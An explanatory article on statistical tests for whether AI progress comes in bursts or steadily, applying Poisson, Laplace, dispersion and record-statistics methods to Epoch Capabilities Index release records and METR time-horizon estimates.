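# Statistical tests for sudden jumps and steady progress in the history of AI

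## What AI histories record, and what steady and episodic progress mean

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by recording when new models are released and how well they do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Some researchers see steady improvement in these records, while others see bursts separated by quiet periods. Scores and release dates are noisy, so a record looks uneven even when the underlying pace is constant. Statistical tests check whether a record is more uneven than a steady pace with noise would plausibly produce.

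The disagreement is largely about the same years. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has reported a "steady exponential increase" in the length of the tasks that models complete, with a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, describes a single acceleration in 2024. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) describes long stasis broken by leaps, and uses this pattern to divide the history since 1943 into five eras. The paper cites Epoch AI's 2024 break in support of its leaps, but Epoch AI's index was already climbing by about 8 points a year before the break, which is hard to reconcile with stasis.

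### Dates and scores

A release history lists the dates when models were released, whatever their quality. A capability history adds a measured score to each date. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date, and a model that raises the frontier sets a record.

The table shows the records set in 2025 in a dataset that Epoch AI used in September 2026. Scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose construction is explained below. The waits and gains come from subtracting dates and scores.

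| Model | Release date, 2025 | Days since last record | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March | | 144.63 | |
| o3 | 16 April | 16 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 10 June | 55 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 58 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October | 61 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 42 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 23 | 155.07 | 2.01 |

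GPT-5 Pro counts for as much as GPT-5 in a release history, but it counts for little in a capability history because it raised the record by only 0.29 points. It may not have set a record at all, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for its score runs from 148.88 to 152.47. Dating a model also takes judgement. The dataset behind Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the same Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April, which would shorten the wait before o3 from 16 days to 7.

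### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark makes a poor capability history, because it separates models only in a middle range. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%, and the frontier often crosses the useful range within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

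score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%, so equal steps in capability add less and less to the score as it approaches 100%. With a larger slope, scores rise from near 0 to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

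Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those benchmarks. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Model A's capability is then two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are three units apart. Model B has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore two units more capable than A and should score about 98% on the easy benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by a least-squares fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results because these would link too few benchmarks.

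The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale of the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 10 points therefore means half the distance between those two models, and it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" because the zero point is arbitrary.

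The fit does not use release dates, so if the frontier rises in a straight line, the formula did not impose that line. It does assume that one number can describe a model. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scores 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 19% on the research-level FrontierMath. The formula can account for this gap because FrontierMath is harder, but it accounts less well for specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. They also acknowledge, in their plain-language account, that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks without improving them across the board.

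### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which range from choices that take a second or so (which of four files probably contains a password?) to projects of many hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks under a clock, and for most of them the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, with every attempt marked as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fitted the curve

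probability of success = σ(β × (log horizon − log task length)).

This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, but it uses the time a task takes humans instead of a difficulty that researchers infer from the models' scores. Fitting the curve gives each model a horizon and a steepness β. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the model should complete about one in five tasks that are four times as long as its 50% horizon, or close to four hours. A model is therefore not necessarily reliable on tasks shorter than its horizon, and the horizon does not measure how long the model itself works. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which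 implies a constant doubling time. They estimated it at 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249.

Later re-estimates can change histories of this kind. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the models' time horizons. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks expected to take them eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

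The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' capability scores account for 85% of the variation in log time horizon. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that both measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training. This makes their agreement weaker corroboration than it sounds.

### Four things that "jump" can mean

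Much of the argument about jumps arises because people use the word "jump" for different patterns. The invented histories below all start at 10 and end at 28 six years later.

| Pattern | Score in years 0 to 6 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 10, 13, 16, 19, 22, 25, 28 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Level jump | 10, 12, 14, 22, 24, 26, 28 | 2, 2, 8, 2, 2, 2 |
| Slope change | 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 |
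| Smooth acceleration | 10, 10.5, 12, 14.5, 18, 22.5, 28 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 |

Every row has the same average growth, 3 points a year. As M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) point out about electronic components in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, a long-run rate cannot distinguish many small gains from one concentrated gain. In a level jump, the score jumps once and then resumes its old slope. In a slope change, no single year is exceptional, but every year after a certain date (the breakpoint) brings a larger gain than the years before it. Smooth acceleration has no breakpoint, so anyone who names one has imposed it on the data. The slope-change and smooth-acceleration rows never differ by more than 2 points. If these were ECI points, that gap would be well within the 90% intervals that Epoch AI gives for frontier models in 2026, which are about six points wide.

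A burst is a pattern in release dates, so it can be identified without scores. Suppose nine models appear in months 1, 2, 3, 16, 17, 18, 31, 32 and 33. A constant release rate would rarely produce three such tight clusters. If each model adds 2 points, progress is even per release but uneven per year. Epoch AI warns that some ways of preparing the data make progress look faster simply because developers release models more often.

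Real histories may mix the patterns. Epoch AI's best-fitting description of recent years combines a jump in level with a change in slope, both at the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Episodic progress in the strong sense also requires long stretches with little change between the jumps.

### Null models, false alarms and missed jumps

Testing for a jump requires a null model, which is a description of steady progress, including its noise, that is precise enough to generate artificial histories. For the table above, one null model would be that each year's gain is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2.

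The largest gain in the level-jump history is 8. Under this null model, about 4% of six-year histories contain at least one gain of 8 or more. This 4% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model were true. It is not the probability that progress was steady. The p-value also depends heavily on the assumed noise. With a standard deviation of 3 instead of 2, it is about 25%, and the jump is unremarkable. An analyst who tested only the year of the jump, ignoring that it was chosen for having the largest gain, would get 0.6% with a standard deviation of 2 and be far too confident.

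The false positive rate is how often a test reports a jump when there was none. An analyst who reports a jump whenever the p-value is below 5% will be wrong in 5% of steady histories, provided that the null model is right. Power is how often the test detects a real jump, and it can be very low with short records. If one of the six years includes a real jump of 3 extra points, equal to an extra year's progress, and the noise is unchanged, the test on the largest gain detects the jump about 22% of the time. It detects a jump of 5 extra points only about 56% of the time. Finding no jump with such a test is therefore weak evidence for steady progress.

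Ho and colleagues measured both quantities for their own detector. They generated artificial benchmark results, fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier, and declared an acceleration when the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of artificial histories with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the detector never missed one, a hundred periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the detector for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

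### Constant rates and stationary processes

A process is stationary when its statistical properties do not change over time. A steadily rising score is not stationary, because its average is higher in year 6 than in year 1, but its yearly gains may be stationary. Many tests therefore use the differences between successive scores rather than the scores themselves. For time horizons, the differences have to be between logarithms, because the gains in minutes keep growing when the doubling time is constant.

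Stationary gains can look uneven, though. If each year had a one in five chance of a 15-point gain and otherwise brought no gain, the gains would be stationary because the rule never changes. The expected gain would be 3 points every year, but the history would consist of flat stretches and leaps. A constant average also doesn't guarantee that gains are stationary, because the scatter around it might widen from year to year. A claim that progress has a "constant rate" therefore doesn't specify how gains vary around the average, which we need to know to judge whether a gain of 8 points is surprising.

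### Forecasts and early warning

Forecasts depend heavily on which pattern the forecaster assumes. After a level jump, a forecaster should start from the new level and keep the old slope. After a slope change, the old slope is misleading, and if progress accelerates smoothly, any straight-line forecast will eventually be too low. In METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon doubles every 196 days in the full series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. All three are steady exponential trends, and they differ because the forecaster starts from a different date. Extended for a year, they multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

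Whether progress is steady or sudden also matters for safety rules. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of frontier models have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide on safeguards. If progress is steady, a developer can see a dangerous threshold coming and use the trend to schedule evaluations, but a large level jump could carry a model past the threshold between two evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the base rate of such jumps as fairly low, based on a historical search across many technologies, but acknowledges that a big enough shift in methods could make that history a poor guide. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes sudden, broad improvements as rare, and adds that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from past trends.

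Tests on public data also face a delay that better statistics cannot remove, because public histories date a model by its release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that gradual progress leaves time to observe, develop safety measures and adapt governance, but that when capabilities grow quickly inside laboratories and spread slowly, outsiders may see little until a developer decides to deploy. Evenly spaced releases can therefore hide uneven progress in the laboratory, and a cluster of releases may reflect developers' schedules more than any change in what their models could do.

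## Testing whether frontier releases arrive at a constant rate

Dates can look clustered by chance alone. If records arrive at random, one every 60 days on average, more than a fifth of the waits will be shorter than 15 days and about one in seven will be longer than 120 days. A test for bursts has to allow for this unevenness. The usual null model is the homogeneous Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate. Reliability engineers use it to model breakdowns, and NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* lists it among the basic models for repairable machines, along with versions in which the rate changes.

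### What a constant rate predicts

Let λ be the rate, in events per day. If we divide a period of t days into m very short slices, each slice contains an event with probability λt/m, regardless of what happened in the others. The probability that all m slices are empty is (1 − λt/m)^m, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices shrink. This is also the probability that the wait for the next event exceeds t, so the gaps between events follow an exponential distribution. Its mean and standard deviation (SD) are both 1/λ, so the ratio of SD to mean is 1 whatever the rate.

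The number of events in the period is the number of slices that contain an event. Its mean is m × λt/m = λt. Its variance is m × (λt/m) × (1 − λt/m), which approaches λt as m grows. Counts from a Poisson process therefore have a variance equal to their mean.

Bursty sequences usually don't fit the first prediction. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) explains that the gaps between their events often have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very long waits are far more common than in an exponential distribution.

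### Three test statistics

The index of dispersion uses the counts. Divide the history into k windows of equal length, count the events in each, and compute

I = variance of the counts / mean of the counts.

A value of I well above 1 suggests clustering or a changing rate, and a value well below 1 suggests regular spacing. If the rate is constant, (k − 1) × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value.

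The Laplace test is aimed at a trend in the rate. If the rate is constant, then the dates of m events in a period of length T are scattered uniformly over it. Their average should lie near the midpoint T/2, with a standard deviation of T/√(12m). The statistic is

U = (average date − T/2) / (T/√(12m)).

If events arrive at a constant rate, U approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 occur roughly 5% of the time. A positive U means that events are concentrated towards the end of the period. If the period ends on an event, the analyst leaves that event out of the average, because the choice of period fixes its date.

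Goh and Barabási, in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, proposed a coefficient based on the gaps. In the form that *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) gives, it is

B = (SD − mean) / (SD + mean).

B is −1 when all gaps are equal and 0 for a long Poisson sequence, and it approaches 1 when a long sequence has extremely uneven gaps. The maximum is lower for short sequences. With 17 gaps, B is at most about 0.61, which it reaches when one gap takes up the entire period. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) introduces a version of B that corrects for this.

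B depends only on the mean and SD of the gaps, so it ignores their order. Goh and Barabási separate two sources of burstiness: a wide spread of gap lengths, and memory, meaning that short gaps tend to follow short ones and long gaps tend to follow long ones. They found that natural phenomena have both, while in human activity memory is weak and burstiness comes mainly from the spread of gap lengths.

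### The dates of ECI records

In early July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced an analysis of how long each model led the ECI, and Epoch AI has published the data behind it. The table below starts with GPT-4 and combines records set on the same day into one entry under the highest-scoring model.

| Date | Model | Days since last record | Days since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | | 0 |
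| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 352 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 | 392 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 34 | 426 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 464 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 84 | 548 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 96 | 644 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 742 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 22 | 764 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 55 | 819 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 58 | 877 |
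| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 938 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 980 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 1,003 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1,059 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 1,087 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 1,136 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 1,183 |

The last row depends on the edition of the index. When Claude Fable 5 appeared, ProPakistani, a news site, reported its score as 161 against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which made it a record. In the July data, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 has 161.00, so Claude Fable 5 no longer counts as a record. This makes no difference to the Laplace test if the period still ends on 9 June, because the average excludes that date either way. Removing the final gap also barely changes the ratio of SD to mean.

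Two other dates are debatable. Epoch AI's July data list one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and another on 31 March, and the September dataset uses the later date. Claude 3 Opus has a version date of 29 February 2024 but a publication date of 4 March. Neither choice changes the results below by much.

The 16 records between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 fall on average 764.4 days after GPT-4, which is 172.9 days later than the midpoint of the period, 591.5 days. Dividing this difference by 1,183/√(12 × 16) = 85.4 days gives a Laplace test statistic of U = 2.03.

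The index of dispersion is calculated from the number of records in equal windows of time. The period divides exactly into seven windows of 169 days, which contain 0, 0, 4, 2, 3, 4 and 3 of the 16 records. The mean is 2.29 and the variance is 2.90, so the index is 1.27. If the first gap is left out, the history starts at Claude 3 Opus, and five windows of about 166 days contain 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3 of the 15 remaining records.

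| Statistic | Constant rate | All 17 gaps | Without the first gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, days | | 69.6 | 51.9 |
| SD of gaps, days | equal to the mean | 76.3 | 23.6 |
| SD/mean | about 1 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Burstiness B | about 0 | 0.05 | −0.38 |
| Index of dispersion | about 1 | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Laplace U | 0, give or take 1 | 2.03 | 0.39 |

### One gap decides the verdict

With all 17 gaps, the spacing looks like that of a Poisson process, except that the Laplace test gives a p-value of about 4% for a rising rate. Without the year in which GPT-4 held the record, the evidence for a trend disappears, with a p-value of about 69%, and the remaining records are much more evenly spaced than would be expected by chance. Fewer than one constant-rate history in a thousand would have 16 gaps with an SD/mean as low as 0.45. Dropping the longest gap makes the rest look more regular, but if the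 analyst also drops the longest of 17 gaps from every simulated history, the proportion is still below four in a thousand.

The full set of 17 gaps therefore appears to fit a Poisson process only by coincidence, because one very long gap and 16 fairly even ones together produce an SD close to the mean.

The long gap is unusual but not extreme. It takes up 30% of the period, and if releases arrived at a constant rate, about 6% of histories with 17 gaps would contain one that took up at least that share. Its length also depends on a small difference in scores, because Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead by 1.04 points, while Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's score is 12 points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that a significance threshold would lengthen several leads.

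The result still depends on the first gap if a model must beat the last counted record by at least 2 points. With this threshold, GPT-4's record lasts 426 days, until GPT-4o, and only ten gaps remain. Their SD/mean is 1.01 with the first gap and 0.47 without it, almost the same as before.

The index of dispersion also depends on how the history is divided into windows. For the full history, it is 1.27 with seven windows of 169 days, which suggests slight clustering, and 0.83 with 13 windows of 91 days, which suggests slight regularity. The second value falls to 0.70 if o3-pro, which was released exactly on a boundary, is counted in the later window. None of these values is far enough from 1 to reject a constant rate, but an analyst who tried several window lengths and reported only one could make the releases look either clustered or regular.

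The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for the long first lead. Either GPT-4 was exceptional for its time, which would make the gap an outlier, or competition has grown fiercer since, which would make the gap the early part of a rising rate. Records from before 2023 could help to decide, because a rate that had been rising for years should have left even longer gaps earlier. Epoch AI starts at GPT-4 because scores for earlier models are too noisy, but it considers long earlier leads unlikely, based on provisional estimates. This weakly favours the outlier explanation. A model far ahead of its rivals also takes longer to beat, so the wait for the next record depends partly on the size of the last one.

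### A rising rate can look like bursts

An index of dispersion above 1 does not by itself indicate bursts. Suppose that a laboratory watcher expects two releases per quarter in the first half of a history and six per quarter in the second half, with Poisson scatter around each figure. The average expected count is 4. The total variance is the Poisson variance, also 4 on average, plus the variance between the two expected counts, which is another 4. The index is 8/4 = 2, though the releases never cluster around each other. In general,

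I = 1 + (variance of the expected counts / average expected count).

If the rate is constant but releases arrive in close pairs, with an average of two pairs per quarter, the mean count is again 4. Each pair adds two releases, so the variance is 2² × 2 = 8, and the index is again 2. A steady increase in the number of companies releasing models could produce a changing rate, and rivals launching in response to each other could produce close pairs.

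Clustered releases can also look like a trend. If releases come in independent pairs, the standard deviation of the Laplace statistic U is √2 times what its formula assumes, so U exceeds ±1.96 in about 17% of histories with no trend, instead of 5%. The Lewis–Robinson test reduces this problem by dividing U by the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean, which allows for independent gaps that are more or less variable than exponential ones. On the full ECI history, this lowers the statistic from 2.03 to 1.85 and raises the p-value from 4% to about 6%. The evidence for a rising rate is therefore borderline, and whether it is significant at the 5% level depends on what the test assumes about the variability of the gaps.

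When the release rate may be rising, an analyst can change the unit of time to remove the trend before testing for bursts.

1. Fit a smooth rate λ(t) to the dates, for example one that grows exponentially.
2. Replace each calendar date t with the total rate accumulated up to it, the integral of λ from 0 to t. A day on which the fitted rate is twice as high then counts for twice as much.
3. Compute the gaps between the transformed dates. If the events follow a Poisson process with the fitted rate, these gaps are exponential with an SD/mean near 1. Bursts push the ratio higher.

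For the ECI records, the best-fitting exponential rate doubles about every 443 days, so it is more than six times as high at the end as at the start. GPT-4's lead was 5.1 times the average gap in calendar time but only 2.3 times the average in transformed time. The SD/mean of all 17 gaps falls from 1.10 to 0.53. Removing the trend therefore gives the same result as removing the first gap, with no sign of bursts and spacing more regular than random.

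This works only if the trend has few parameters. A model with a separate rate for every quarter would treat each cluster as part of the trend, leaving no clustering to detect. Even the two-parameter trend used here makes the leftover gaps somewhat more even than they would be if the analyst knew the true rate.

Memory, the correlation between each gap and the next, is 0.26 across the 16 gaps after GPT-4, mostly because three long waits (84, 96 and 98 days) came in a row. With 15 pairs of neighbouring gaps, chance alone typically produces correlations of about that size, so this result is little evidence against a constant rate.

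### Same-day records and launch calendars

Merging same-day records removes the shortest gaps, which makes any release history look more regular. After Claude 3 Opus, a Poisson process with the observed average gap would produce five or six gaps shorter than 22 days, and the table contains none. But five dates in the table each had a second record that was merged with the first. On four of them OpenAI released two models together: o1-preview with o1-mini, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each with a Pro version. Counting each model separately, in ascending order of score, adds five gaps of zero days. The SD/mean then rises from 0.45 to 0.77 without GPT-4's lead, which is not unusual for a constant rate, and from 1.10 to 1.36 with it.

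Merging is the better choice for the OpenAI pairs, because one decision by one company produced both releases. The fifth case is harder because it involves two companies. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and both scored above the previous record. If 18 releases fell at random on the 831 days from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the chance that at least two would share a date is about 17%.

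However, launches cluster on certain weekdays. Of the 18 dates in the table, eight are Tuesdays, eight are Thursdays, one is a Monday and one is a Wednesday. (Dating Claude 3 Opus by its publication would turn one Thursday into a Monday.) If releases occurred only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, the chance of at least one shared date would be close to a half. The coincidence of 5 February is therefore weak evidence that either company was reacting to the other.

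A preference for certain weekdays hardly affects gaps of several weeks, but it is direct evidence that companies choose these dates. Other scheduling habits could affect the gaps more. A company that upgrades its main model every few months will produce more regular gaps than a Poisson process would. OpenAI set the top score on 12 of the 17 dates after GPT-4, so much of the regularity in the table may come from its release schedule.

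Competition can make release dates depend on one another. A company may bring a launch forward in response to a rival, which creates clusters, or delay it to avoid sharing news coverage, which spreads releases out. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes a possible cluster. Anthropic released two models on 9 November 2026, OpenAI released two on 17 November, and Google released three between 10 and 18 November. TecAdmin calls OpenAI's launch an answer to the others, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether it was a response or a coincidence of plans made months earlier. The month also stands out because it was busy, so a p-value calculated without accounting for that selection would be far too small.

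The order of events in the same weeks depends on how models are dated. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had moved past Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. Yet TecAdmin dates Claude Fable 5.2 one day before Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore never led if models are ordered by release date, but ordering them by when their scores were published produces a change of leader.

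Competition could also make releases cluster while product cycles space them evenly, and the two effects could cancel out. An SD/mean near 1 is therefore compatible with independent releases at a constant rate, but does not prove that the releases were independent.

### How little 17 gaps can detect

*Tests For An Increasing Trend In The Intensity Of A Poisson Process* (Bain et al., 1985) compared the power of several tests to detect rising rates, including rates that rise in a single step. The Laplace test was among the most powerful, but its power is limited with only 16 usable dates. If the rate of a Poisson process doubled exactly halfway through a history of that size, the test at the 5% level would detect the change about 20% of the time. It would detect a tripling about 40% of the time and a quadrupling about 56% of the time.

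Bursts of releases are also hard to detect. With 16 records in seven windows, the index of dispersion must exceed 2.1 for the p-value to fall below 5%. If all the records came in close pairs, with the pairs scattered at random, the index would exceed 2.1 only about 30% of the time. With so little data, the test will usually fail to reject a constant rate even when releases are strongly clustered.

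After GPT-4's lead, the first eight gaps between records average 58 days and the last eight average 46, so the rate of records rose by a factor of 1.28. If the gaps are exponentially distributed, the 95% interval for this factor runs from 0.46 to 3.5, so the data are consistent with the pace having either halved or tripled. If the gaps are as regular as they look, the interval narrows to roughly 0.8 to 2.0. The narrower interval holds only if this regularity is a lasting feature of how companies schedule releases, which 16 gaps are too few to confirm.

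The Laplace test needs about 92 dates to detect, with 80% power, a doubling of the rate halfway through the period. At one record every 52 days, collecting that many dates would take 13 years.

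## Why record-setting produces bursts by itself

A frontier consists only of record scores, so it can rise quickly at first and then stall for long periods even if the process that generates the scores never changes. The constant-rate null model from the previous section is therefore appropriate only if the underlying scores would produce records at a constant rate.

### Draws from a fixed distribution

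Suppose that every attempt at a benchmark is an independent draw from the same distribution of scores, so that nobody is getting any better. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, sets out the standard result. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, provided that ties are impossible. The expected number of records in n attempts is

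1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58 for large n.

This is about 5.2 for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000. The first ten attempts alone produce 2.9 records on average.

Krug also shows that whether one attempt sets a record is independent of whether earlier attempts did. The probability that the next w attempts after attempt n all fail is therefore

n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × … × (n + w − 1)/(n + w) = n/(n + w).

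After 100 attempts, the current record has a 50% chance of lasting another 100 attempts and a 10% chance of lasting another 900. When w is large, the probability of waiting exactly w attempts for the next record falls roughly as 1/w², a power law with an exponent of 2. The tail is so heavy that the expected wait is infinite. Heavy-tailed waits can therefore appear even when every attempt is independent and nothing episodic happens.

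### Scores that drift upward

A fixed distribution describes no progress at all. The simplest model of steady progress adds a constant amount c to the average score with each attempt:

score of attempt n = c × n + noise.

In *Records in stochastic processes*, Wergen (2012) calls this the Linear Drift Model and traces it to work by Ballerini and Resnick in the 1980s. They proved that the probability of a record settles at a constant value if the noise has a finite mean. This makes the model a suitable null for a frontier, because its scores improve steadily and the records follow from them.

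The probability has a simple formula if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often approximates the best of many independent tries. A developer that releases the best of many training runs might produce noise of roughly this kind. If b is the scale of the noise, attempt n sets a record with probability

(1 − e^(−c/b)) / (1 − e^(−nc/b)),

which settles at 1 − e^(−c/b). The table gives the expected number of records for a drift of 0.01b per attempt, which is about 0.8% of the noise's standard deviation, and for a drift ten times as fast.

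| Attempts | No drift | Drift of 0.01b | Drift of 0.1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 11 to 100 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 85.6 |
| Total | 7.5 | 15.1 | 97.9 |

With the faster drift, the share of attempts that set a record soon settles at just under one in ten. But the first ten attempts still produce an average of 3.3 records, because early scores have few previous scores to beat. A history that begins with a benchmark's first results will therefore open with a cluster of records even under steady progress.

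Once the rate has settled, Gumbel noise gives independent records. If models also appear at a constant rate, the result is close to the Poisson process described in the previous section. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011) found in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables with a linear trend* that other kinds of noise make records depend on one another. A record makes another on the next attempt less likely than usual if the noise is normally distributed, but more likely with some heavy-tailed noise. Clusters of records can therefore arise from steady drift and occasional extreme scores, without any change in the pace of progress.

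Normally distributed noise would make records more evenly spaced than events in a Poisson process. The ECI records after GPT-4 are also more evenly spaced than that, and such noise may have contributed, although launch calendars could explain it too.

### More attempts per year

These results measure time in attempts, while AI histories usually use dates. The difference matters when the number of attempts per year changes. In a model by Yang that Krug reviews, the distribution of scores is fixed but the number of attempts grows exponentially. Each doubling of the total number of attempts adds about 0.7 records. If the total doubles every year, records arrive at a steady rate of about 0.7 per year, even though the typical attempt never improves. A constant number of records per year is therefore weak evidence that the underlying methods are improving steadily.

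Growing participation does not always explain how often records fall, though. Yang estimated that the pool of Olympic athletes grew by about 8% between Games, which would produce a record in a given event at only about 7% of Games, but athletes broke records much more often.

*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) tested the waiting times between records in 171 histories from sport, games, biology and technology, each with at least ten records. In about two-thirds of the histories, the tests could not reject an exponential distribution of waiting times, which both a constant rate and Yang's model predict. This may be partly because some histories had too few records for the tests to detect a departure from that distribution.

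Their study also shows that an analyst who keeps only the records misses changes in the rest of the field. In the New York City Marathon, the course record fell by 15% in the first five years and by only another 5% in the next 40. Yet among the top 100 runners, the gap between the winners and the rest widened after the early 1980s. Fitting the drift model to AI likewise requires the scores of models that did not reach the frontier, because those scores help separate the drift from the noise.

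### Yin and Wang's nine domains

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that technological frontiers advance in bursts. It draws on 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, protein structures, Formula 1 racing and data science competitions on Kaggle. The AI data cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, a public repository of benchmark results.

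Yin and Wang put the attempts at each task in order and marked the ones that set records. For each attempt, they measured Q, the number of attempts since the last record, and W, the number until the next. They report three patterns in all nine domains.

- The waiting time W is heavy-tailed. Its distribution approximately follows a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, so most attempts fall within a few long periods without a record.
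- The average number of records grows faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, as it would with a fixed distribution, but more slowly than in direct proportion to it.
- Q and W are positively correlated, so a task that has gone a long time without a record tends to wait longer for the next. The number of records also varies between tasks far more than it would if records were independent, with a variance roughly proportional to the square of the mean.

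Yin and Wang explain these patterns by treating a solution as a combination of many components, each with its own score. With some probability, an innovator attempts a radical reset, which draws new scores for all the components. Otherwise, the innovator starts from the best existing solution and redraws the score of one component until it improves, then moves on to the next. The next component may be easy to improve, so records cluster. If a component already has a high score, most attempts to improve it fail and the frontier stalls.

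In this model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n/ln n, so increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of records by about 6.7. The expected number would rise by a factor of 1.4 with a fixed distribution, and by 10 if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record. The model predicts that waits between records follow a power law whose exponent rises from 2 for short waits to 3 for long ones.

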